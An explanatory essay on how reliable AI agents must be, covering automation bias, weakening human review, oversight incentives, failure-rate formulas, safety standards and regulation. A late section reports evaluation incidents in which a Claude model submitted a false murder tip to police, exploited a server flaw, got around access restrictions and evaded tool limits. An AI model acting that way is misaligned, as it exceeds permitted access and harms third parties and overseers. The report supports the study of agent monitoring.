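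Parasuraman and Manzey also examined automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. They found that training and instructions could not prevent it and that it affected teams as well as individuals. Telling the clerk to be careful is therefore a weak precaution, and a second clerk who sees the same draft may make the same mistake.

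People also miss rare targets more often than common ones when no automation is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

That decline in performance is large, but far too small to produce a valley. Tools became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the share of all images in which searchers overlooked a tool fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. If a clerk's miss rate rose at the same pace as the agent improved, cutting the agent's failure rate to a tenth would still cut uncaught failures to about a quarter. To produce the second row of the table above, her miss rate would have to rise much faster than rarity alone made it rise in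 this experiment.

Studies of automated aids also support the simplest version of the argument only in part. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a problem or raise an alarm. People did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time, and above that level their performance tended to improve with the aid's reliability. These results suggest that people often keep using a poor aid when they should ignore it, which counts against Cook's claim that clumsy AI is not dangerous. The averages mostly reflect ordinary cases, though, so they could hide worse performance on the rare occasions when a good aid fails.

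People can also trust a good aid too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if signals and non-signals were equally common. The aid also showed how certain each of its judgments was. Participants still did little better than predicted by the least efficient ways of combining their judgments with the aid's, and they used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. This was mainly because they disregarded the aid too often.

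### People checking language models

Doctors make more mistakes when a language model gives them bad advice. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice that one group received on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, while the group that received the original advice scored 84.9%.

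The trial shows that trained professionals let serious AI errors through, but it doesn't test whether they let more through as errors become rarer. Half of the altered group's cases contained an error, far more than most companies would accept from an agent.

Evidence from ordinary work comes mainly from programming, where one developer usually reviews another's changes before they take effect. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 of their pull requests, or proposed code changes. By April 2026 pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level, and AI had written about 90% of them.

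The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the company's total number of pull requests had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but it can't show what happened to p and m separately. The AI may have made fewer mistakes, offsetting the reduced review. The lost reviews may have been catching few serious mistakes. Or more mistakes may have got through unnoticed so far, since developers undo a change only after they find something wrong with it. The researchers point out that their measures miss many defects,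 as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The number of reversals per developer also rose by about 40%, which means more work for whoever has to deal with them.

Complacency only partly explains the decline in review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same developer in the same month, controlling for size. Changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Reviewers seem to have had less time for all changes, and there was no sign that they relaxed when they saw an AI label.

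*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with them. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused most of it. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from the kind of people who now run many agents.

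Using AI to review code does not seem to solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that developers who used AI for review had less difficulty with the volume of reviews. Interviews suggested that some developers start using it because they already have too much to review.

### Why nobody has measured the full valley

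None of these studies shows uncaught failures rising and then falling as a system improves. Most find only that people miss a larger share of errors under some condition, which is necessary for that pattern but doesn't establish it.

Measuring the peak directly takes a lot of work. Researchers would need to check about 11,600 finished decisions from each agent to distinguish the 1% in the first row of the table from the 1.4% in the second, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Someone would have to work out the right answer for each decision without seeing the draft.

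A company can get most of the information it needs with far less effort by measuring p and m separately. It can estimate p by testing the agent on requests with known answers, and m by adding drafts with deliberate errors to the clerk's queue. Twenty such drafts would usually be enough to tell a clerk who misses 10% of errors from one who misses 70%. The company has to keep any planted errors she approves from reaching customers. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's own, because m will look too low if they are easier to spot.

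### Why attention costs more as AI improves

Economists have shown how a valley could arise even if the clerk never gets tired or distracted. Suppose checking a draft takes effort she values at 20 cents and catches 80% of mistakes, and the company pays her $5 for every correct decision. If p is the chance that a draft is wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.8 × p, which earns her an extra $4 × p on average. That is worth the effort only if p is above 5%.

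Constant pay for the supervisor is enough to make safety fall and then recover as the agent improves. When the agent's failure rate is just above 5%, she checks its decisions, and about 1% of them end up wrong. Once the rate drops just below 5%, she stops checking, and about 5% end up wrong. The uncaught failure rate then falls as the agent improves, but it doesn't get back to 1% until the agent's own failure rate is 1%.

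The company could raise her bonus, but getting her to check would take $0.25/p per correct decision, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.5%, that is $50, and the company would pay it on nearly every draft because nearly all decisions are correct. If each mistake costs $150, checking prevents only about 60 cents of losses per draft. Checking is still worth the 20 cents of effort, but the company can't afford the bonus that would make her do it.

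Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, a company might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, using it without supervision and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a related argument that organisations may hold back investment in AI reliability when they value the information people gather for themselves.

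Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes may need smaller increases, but any scheme based only on accuracy requires payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks don't help, because the agent's mistakes are just as rare in the drafts the company checks.

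The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. In the example, a fine of $0.25/p for each missed mistake would give the clerk the same incentive as the bonus and cost far less, because she would rarely have to pay it. But at a failure rate of 0.01%, a single oversight would cost her $2,500, and few people would take a job on those terms.

Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for catching planted errors. If 5% of the drafts contain one, a bonus of $5 for each error caught is enough to make checking worthwhile, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $5 equals the 20 cents of effort. The bonuses also cost an average of 20 cents per draft, however reliable the agent becomes. The method works only if the clerk can't tell planted errors from real ones. It may also counter the tendency to miss rare targets, because at least one draft in twenty now contains an error.

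These results describe workers who weigh effort against pay and know how often the AI fails. Real reviewers may also check because of professional pride or fear of blame, or they may misjudge the failure rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models these misjudgments and shows that they help determine whether better AI improves joint results. A clerk who thinks the agent fails once in a thousand requests when it fails once in fifty will stop checking too soon.

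**Loss of skill** may also raise m over time. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates how many cases people must work on themselves to keep the ability to do the job without AI. In its basic model, they learn only from cases in which the AI fails. If f is how fast those cases build skill and g is how fast skill fades without practice, the share of cases they must handle is

g / (f × p + g)

If f is ten times g, people have to handle half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% of cases when it fails 1% of the time. At 91%, the AI would save hardly any labour.

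The result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. According to the paper, the required share still rises with reliability unless checking correct work teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But if it teaches half as much, the share in this example rises only from 15% to 17%. A radiologist who reads a normal scan properly surely learns something from it, so the severe version of this problem seems unlikely as long as people really check the work.

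### When imperfect AI makes people safer

An AI system that often fails can still reduce errors if it checks a person's work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a benchmark whose developers considered AI models unsafe for laboratories because they recognised fewer than 70% of hazards. Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant independently notices 70%. Together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), while the researcher alone misses 20%. On a night shift when the researcher notices only half, the pair would miss 15% instead of 50%.

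These illustrative figures assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning and that the two sets of errors are independent. The second assumption can be badly wrong, as the previous section showed. Radpour agrees that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to a mistaken AI.

However, the argument can hold even if the researcher becomes quite complacent. The assistant leaves 30% of hazards for her to find alone. The pair does worse than she would without help only if she misses more than two thirds of those, which is more than three times the fifth she would normally miss.

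The refund clerk has much less protection than the researcher, who can still see the room for herself when the laboratory assistant misses a hazard. If the refund agent makes a mistake, the wrong decision takes effect unless the clerk objects. The laboratory assistant's main risk is making the researcher less careful, while the refund agent can make the clerk less careful and also adds errors of its own.

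Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together, even when the target is rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI, as is usual. In the other, AI first gave each set of images a risk score, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. The radiologists could also see areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

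Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. The share of cancers missed therefore fell by about a quarter, even though a single radiologist now read most of the images. Interim results had shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

The improvement is less certain than those percentages suggest. The cancers that screening "missed" are those that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, and they were only 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the detection rates, this implies that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. These extra cases account for most of the increase from 73.8% to 80.5%, and some may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. If there were a valley here, the AI would have made screening worse,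 and the trial is still strong evidence that it didn't.

### What separates the good cases from the bad ones

**Who decides first** matters. The screening AI went first, but it gave the radiologists a score and some marks and left the decision to them. The refund agent presents a finished decision, and the easiest thing for the clerk to do is accept it. A second radiologist also read the images that the AI scored as most likely to show cancer, so the extra attention went to cases where cancer was less rare. A refund agent's stated confidence could be used to direct extra attention in the same way if it reliably separated right decisions from wrong ones, but most of the models in the earlier tests did this poorly.

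Predictable weaknesses help supervisors for the same reason. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others over AI that is fairly good at everything, because people then know which tasks to check.

**Independent work** gives the person a chance to disagree. Suppose the clerk decides each request before she sees the agent's decision, and someone else settles any disagreement. If the clerk is wrong 5% of the time, the agent is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both make the same wrong decision on only 0.1% of requests. They disagree on about 7%. The clerk spends as much time as she would without the agent, and settling disagreements takes more time, so a company might use this arrangement only for large refunds. Misleadingly worded requests would fool both of them more often than this calculation assumes.

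**Visible errors** are easier to correct. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that warning systems that miss events appear to be more harmful than those that raise false alarms. A setting that gave four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. A false alarm prompts someone to check and find the error, but nothing prompts a check when the system misses an event. False alarms still use up attention, and the reviewers at the software company had little to spare.

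Someone also has to discover the AI's errors after the decision. Screening programmes learn about missed cancers because the women later become ill and doctors record the diagnosis. Customers rarely report a refund paid by mistake, so a company that judges how well the clerk and the agent work together by counting complaints could be in the valley for years while its records show steady improvement.

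## What failure rate is acceptable for a given use

An agent that decides 99% of refund requests correctly may be reliable enough for a small shop but not for a large retailer. The acceptable failure rate depends on how many tasks the agent does, how many of its failures cause serious harm, how many of those people catch in time, and how much harm is tolerable.

### Calculating a limit

A company can combine these quantities in one formula:

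acceptable failure rate = tolerable harmful events per year / (tasks per year × share of failures that are serious × share that go uncaught)

Suppose a company can tolerate ten serious mistakes a year, such as sending a large refund to the wrong person. About 5% of the agent's failures are that serious, and 20% of those get past the clerk. With a million requests a year, the limit is

10 / (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.1%

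so the agent has to succeed 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 requests a year, the limit is 10%, and a success rate of 90% is enough.

With only 1,000 requests a year, the formula gives an acceptable failure rate of 100%, because an agent that failed every time would cause just ten serious mistakes. Nobody would want that agent, since its minor mistakes also cost money. The company should therefore repeat the calculation for each level of severity and use the lowest result. If it handles 10,000 requests a year and can tolerate 100 minor mistakes, the acceptable failure rate is 100 / (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.2), or about 5%, which is stricter than the 10% calculated for serious mistakes.

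The formula also shows what to change when the available agent isn't good enough. If the agent fails on 1% of requests, the company could limit it to 100,000 requests a year, or give it all one million and improve the checks until only 2% of serious failures get through.

The share of failures the clerk misses may depend on how often the agent fails, because people tend to check less carefully when mistakes are rare. If she misses 70% of serious failures once the agent is reliable, the limit for a million requests falls from 0.1% to about 0.03%. The company should measure her miss rate with the agent it plans to use.

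### Where the formula breaks down

**Uncertain inputs** can change the acceptable failure rate by more than a factor of ten. If testers found three serious cases among 60 failures, their best estimate of the serious share is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. For a million requests, the acceptable failure rate is then between 0.04% and 0.5%. A cautious company would use 0.04% until it had examined more failures.

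"Tolerable" could also mean either an average of ten serious mistakes a year or no more than ten in any year. An agent that exactly meets the limit causes ten a year on average, so even if its failures are independent, it will cause more than ten in about 42% of years. If ten is the most the company can bear in any year, it should aim for an average of about six, which would keep the chance of exceeding ten to 5% and lower the acceptable failure rate to about 0.06%.

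An average failure rate is misleading when failures happen together, because a shared fault can cause as many mistakes at once as the average would predict over a century. A company might be able to handle ten mistakes by apologising to the customers, but a thousand lawsuits could put it out of business.

**Unbounded losses** can't go into the formula. If one mistake could bankrupt the company, the tolerable number of such mistakes is zero, so the acceptable failure rate is also zero, which no system can meet. The company could instead tolerate one such event in 1,000 years, but the resulting failure rate would usually be too low to demonstrate by testing. A better option is to make the event impossible, for example by capping refunds or giving the agent no access to the main bank account.

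### How established fields set limits

Engineers in older industries rarely describe risk with one number. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying likelihood by consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. A company might expect 50 wrong refusals a year at $150 each, and a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs $750,000. Both have an expected cost of $7,500 a year, but the company can pay for the refusals out of its normal budget, while it may need insurance against the fault.

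**Industrial safety systems.** IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often individual safety functions may fail. One such function is a shutdown that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two ranges for the allowed failure rate.

| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
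|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The first range applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The second applies to functions needed more often or continuously, such as controlling a machine's speed.

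Engineers choose the level by a calculation much like the one for refunds. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years and the owner will accept a burst once in 5,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

A 99.95% success rate does not by itself qualify an AI agent for SIL 3. The levels are based only on dangerous failures of a particular safety function, and the standard also requires stricter design and checking methods at higher levels. For software, it relies mainly on those methods because engineers can seldom measure such low failure rates directly. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends the standard as a model for AI because it ties both the target failure rate and the rigour of development to the consequences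 of failure.

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on more severe failures in large passenger aircraft. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could kill a few people on board, and once in 100,000 hours for a major one, which makes the crew's job significantly harder.

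European guidance explains where the figure of one in a billion came from. In the past, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number the guidance calls arbitrary. Dividing the allowance equally among them gave each failure a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

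The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so meeting the number isn't enough. A company can apply this second rule to AI agents without knowing their failure rate. If one wrong command from a coding agent can destroy both the live database and its only backup, the design breaks the rule.

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 court judgment, an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An employer would therefore probably have to adopt a measure that costs £30,000 a year and prevents £20,000 of expected harm, even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it.

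The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds outer limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 1,000 for most workers and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below about one in a million, it generally doesn't press for further reductions. Between these levels, the employer has to keep looking for affordable improvements.

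The British approach can therefore require more than meeting a fixed limit. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that met its 0.1% limit should still have a $200 cap on refunds if adding one took an afternoon's work.

### Why the units must match

Failure rates per task, per hour and per year can differ by factors of thousands, so they can be meaningfully compared only after conversion to the same unit. For example, safety integrity level (SIL) 3 allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands for a shutdown that is rarely needed, and at most one in 10 million hours for a control that runs continuously.

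*Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends describing AI systems by their mean time between failures, a standard measure in reliability engineering. For an agent, this time depends on the workload as well as the failure rate. An agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks will fail about once a month if it does 1,000 tasks a month, and about every nine hours if it does a million tasks a year.

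The conversion matters most for systems that act continuously. Suppose an AI system adjusts a pump once a minute. To meet even the loosest hourly limit in the table, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, it could make at most one dangerous decision in six million. Princeton University expects that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure and similar fields will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and adds that no current agent comes close. Even at 99.999%, the pump system would make about five wrong decisions a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of them are dangerous and whether anything corrects them.

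### Four uses compared

The same model could help a marketing team think of slogans, write code that a programmer reviews, answer customers without supervision, or control medical equipment. The acceptable failure rate depends on a different property of the failures in each job.

| Use | Reversibility | Visibility of errors | Volume | Severity | What mainly sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
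| Brainstorming | High | High | Low | Low | Severity, which is so low that most failures hardly matter |
| Reviewed coding | High until the code takes effect | Mixed | Moderate | Low to high | Visibility |
| Unattended customer service | Mixed | Low for errors that favour the customer | High | Usually moderate | Volume |
| Medical or infrastructure control | Often none | Mixed | Often continuous | Very high | Severity, together with irreversibility |

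An extremely high failure rate is acceptable for **brainstorming**. If reading a suggestion takes effort worth 20 cents and a good one is worth $10, the tool is useful as long as more than 2% of its suggestions are good. The acceptable rate is much lower if people act on suggestions without checking them, for example by printing a slogan that belongs to a competitor.

The acceptable failure rate for **reviewed coding** depends on whether people and tests can see the mistakes. A bug that stops a program from starting wastes a few minutes, while a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Some steps in the work are also harder to undo than others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easily someone can undo them. Proposing a code change is reversible, and merging it into the program is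 partly reversible. Changing access permissions or releasing code to live users is irreversible and can increase the agent's power to do further damage. A company could accept a 20% failure rate for proposals and still forbid the same agent from changing permissions.

In **unattended customer service**, most individual mistakes cost little, so the limit depends mainly on how many there are. The refund formula fits this case best. Companies can't assume that customers will bear the cost of wrong answers. Princeton University cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

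**Medical and infrastructure control** must meet the strictest limits because one failure can kill people. Control has to be distinguished from advice. When an AI system suggests a dose to a nurse, the nurse and a pharmacy check can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, but a system that sets the dose directly may have neither safeguard.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar criteria to decide which agents need close monitoring. It considers the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that can choose and combine tools freely, or remember things between sessions, has more ways to fail than one that follows a fixed procedure.

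These criteria are a good starting point, but the same kind of task can have very different stakes. Partnership on AI lists scheduling as low-stakes, which fits a team meeting but not urgent surgery. It lists financial transactions as irreversible, although a company can often cancel a refund before the bank processes it.

### Whether matching human error rates is enough

People often argue that an AI system is acceptable once it makes no more mistakes than the people who do the job now. The argument runs roughly as follows:

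1. Society already accepts the harm that human error causes in this job.
2. An AI system with the same or a lower error rate will cause no more harm than people do.
3. Replacing people with the system is therefore acceptable, and refusing to do so when its error rate is lower causes avoidable harm.

This argument is strongest where people's mistakes already do a lot of damage. If clerks wrongly decide 3% of a million refund requests a year and an agent would get 2% wrong, each month of delay in deploying the agent adds about 830 mistakes. Clerks' mistakes harm customers just as the agent's would, but they attract less attention because they are familiar.

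Delaying self-driving cars until they are much safer than human drivers could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used a model to compare allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, early introduction saved more lives in every scenario they examined, in some cases over half a million more. The result depends partly on their assumption that the cars would keep improving after introduction.

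The weakest step is the second, because an error rate measures harm only if four further conditions hold.

**Error rates are comparable only if the errors are equally severe.** If clerks get 3% of requests wrong and each mistake costs $150, their errors cost an average of $4.50 per request. An agent that gets only 1% wrong will cost more, about $6.50 per request, if one in a hundred of its mistakes costs $50,000 and the rest cost $150.

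**Error rates are comparable only if the errors are equally likely to be corrected.** A clerk who wrongly refuses a refund may remember the case an hour later and correct it. Suppose clerks get 3% of decisions wrong and later correct half of those errors, while an agent gets 2% wrong and corrects a tenth. Then 1.5% of the clerks' decisions stay wrong, compared with 1.8% of the agent's.

**The model's errors must be about as independent of one another as human errors are.** A clerk who misunderstands a new policy affects only her own customers, but a model that misapplies it affects every clerk's customers.

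**The human baseline must be fair.** The clerks' 3% error rate may include complicated cases that the company would never give the agent. If the clerks get only 1% of simple requests wrong, an agent that gets 2% of them wrong would make the service worse. The comparison can also be unfair to the agent, for instance if the clerks' figure comes from a quiet week with extra supervision. Analysts' estimates of human error can be wrong by a factor of ten, so the company should measure the clerks and the agent on the same requests.

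The best alternative may also be something other than a person working alone. The Swedish breast screening trial, for example, compared two complete screening procedures and didn't require the AI alone to match a radiologist.

Some people may be worse off even when all four conditions hold. Suppose the agent lowers the overall error rate from 3% to 2%, but raises it from 3% to 8% for the tenth of customers who write in a second language. The other customers' rate falls to about 1.3%. The company makes fewer mistakes overall, but more of them affect people who already had more trouble getting help.

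These objections mean that the comparison should cover the total harm from each complete process, including its worst cases and who bears them, but they don't justify demanding perfection. When an AI system does better on that comparison, withholding it causes avoidable harm. Even then, the British test would require its owner to make any further improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, so doing slightly better than people would be a minimum.

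### Floors set before testing

A company that chooses its limit after seeing the results can easily choose one that the agent meets. Hsu and colleagues propose a draft framework to prevent this at banks and other financial firms. Hsu is a former head of one of the main US bank regulators, and the framework comes largely from people connected with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.

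Under the framework, each deployed agent has a profile that states what it may do, where it may work, how much it may do alone, and which controls contain it. The firm sets minimum results, or floors, before testing begins. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no validated profile, however high its average performance. The profile keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

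The framework has five levels of autonomy, from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside fixed limits. At T2, a person approves every important action. A firm can't claim T2 just because its software has an approval button. If records show that people approve almost everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, where it handles the whole task and calls for help when needed. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers with planted errors.

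A profile expires after a set period or when something important changes, such as the model, its tools or its access rights. The evidence has three levels, depending on whether the firm only describes its agent, tests it, or has an independent assessor test it. The overall level is that of the weakest part, so a thorough test of the agent's permissions can't make up for an untested approval process.

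Hsu and colleagues leave firms and regulators to decide how much risk to accept, so the floors need to be justified by something like the refund formula. A firm could set a floor of 90% because its agent scored 92% in an informal trial, and the framework would record the floor without showing that 90% was safe. Independent assessors could check the test more easily than they could check the judgment that 90% was safe.

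Such a framework would fill a gap in the United States. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance and told banks to rely on their broader risk management instead.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups or a way to fail safely. The provider must test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

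The Act doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for any use. That is sensible for a law that covers both hiring software and power grids, but it leaves the hardest decision to providers and technical standards. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act classifies uses and imposes processes without measuring how reliable a particular deployed agent is, and that it requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy.

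These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Of the four uses compared above, only medical and infrastructure control would normally count as high-risk. An ordinary refund agent would not, even if it made a million decisions a year.

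### How quickly somebody notices

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form, indicating that it might know something about a case, and submitted it.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

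Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of mistake and three others. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

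That judgment may well be right, but the false tip did little harm because the police website's spam filter, not Anthropic's own controls, stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, investigators could have spent weeks on it before anyone knew a model had written it.

The acceptable-rate formula leaves out this delay because it assumes a steady failure rate. But an update or a new kind of request can suddenly raise the rate, and the damage then grows until somebody notices. Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent fail on 10% of requests at the company that receives a million a year. If 5% of failures are still serious and 20% of those still go uncaught, the agent makes about 2.7 uncaught serious mistakes a day. The company reaches its yearly limit of ten in less than four days. If nobody notices the problem for 81 days, the agent will have made about 220.

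Delay can also make a reversible mistake permanent. A company can restore a deleted record only while it still has the backup, and it can stop a payment only before the bank sends the money. An agent whose mistakes are found within an hour may therefore be safer than one that fails half as often but whose mistakes take months to find.

Searching old records is a poor substitute for noticing failures as they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 records of the model's work and found three cases. In August, the company discovered a set of records that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found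 no other case as serious. The wider search gives some reassurance about how often such incidents happen, but it came at least seven months after the January case.

A company can find a large rise in failures much sooner with a small daily check. If the refund agent normally fails on 0.1% of requests, a random daily sample of 30 decisions will contain a mistake on about 3% of days. After the faulty update, it will contain at least one on about 96% of days, so the company would probably find the problem on the first day. This check won't catch a disastrous action that happens only once, such as deleting a database.

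For irreversible actions, Partnership on AI recommends automated monitoring that can stop an agent or call in a person while the agent is still working. It acknowledges that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent and that badly tuned alarms can overwhelm people. A company might therefore monitor payments and deletions in real time and check only a sample of other actions. After its review, Anthropic took the simpler step of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of monitoring them.

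### Who should decide

Setting the number of tolerable harmful events requires deciding whose losses count. The company has a reason to set a strict limit on refunds that the refund agent pays to the wrong person, because it loses that money. But when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses $150 and the company keeps it. If the company alone decides what counts as harmful, it may leave wrongful refusals out of the formula.

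A company can reasonably set its own limit on the failure rate when it bears the losses and can reverse the mistakes. For example, someone can test a coding agent on a copy of their own program without asking permission. When other people bear the losses, the company should have to meet a limit set by those people or by a regulator that answers to them. The company still has to supply the evidence, since it knows the agent best, but an independent assessor should be able to check that evidence.

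The company's own costs come much closer to the total cost of its mistakes if it has to pay for the harm, for example by refunding every wrongly refused customer and compensating them for their trouble. This works poorly when victims don't know that an AI system made a mistake, or when money can't repair the harm. In those cases, a regulator has to set a limit before the harm occurs, as aviation authorities do for aircraft.

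Consent also matters, which is one reason Britain's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. A customer who can choose between the agent and a clerk has accepted some of the risk, provided that the company publishes error rates for both and choosing the clerk doesn't delay the reply by weeks. The Philadelphia police and the families of murder victims had no such choice, because they had no connection with Anthropic's test. An AI company can avoid imposing such risks by testing agents on copies of websites, and by asking the owner's permission first when a test requires the real site.
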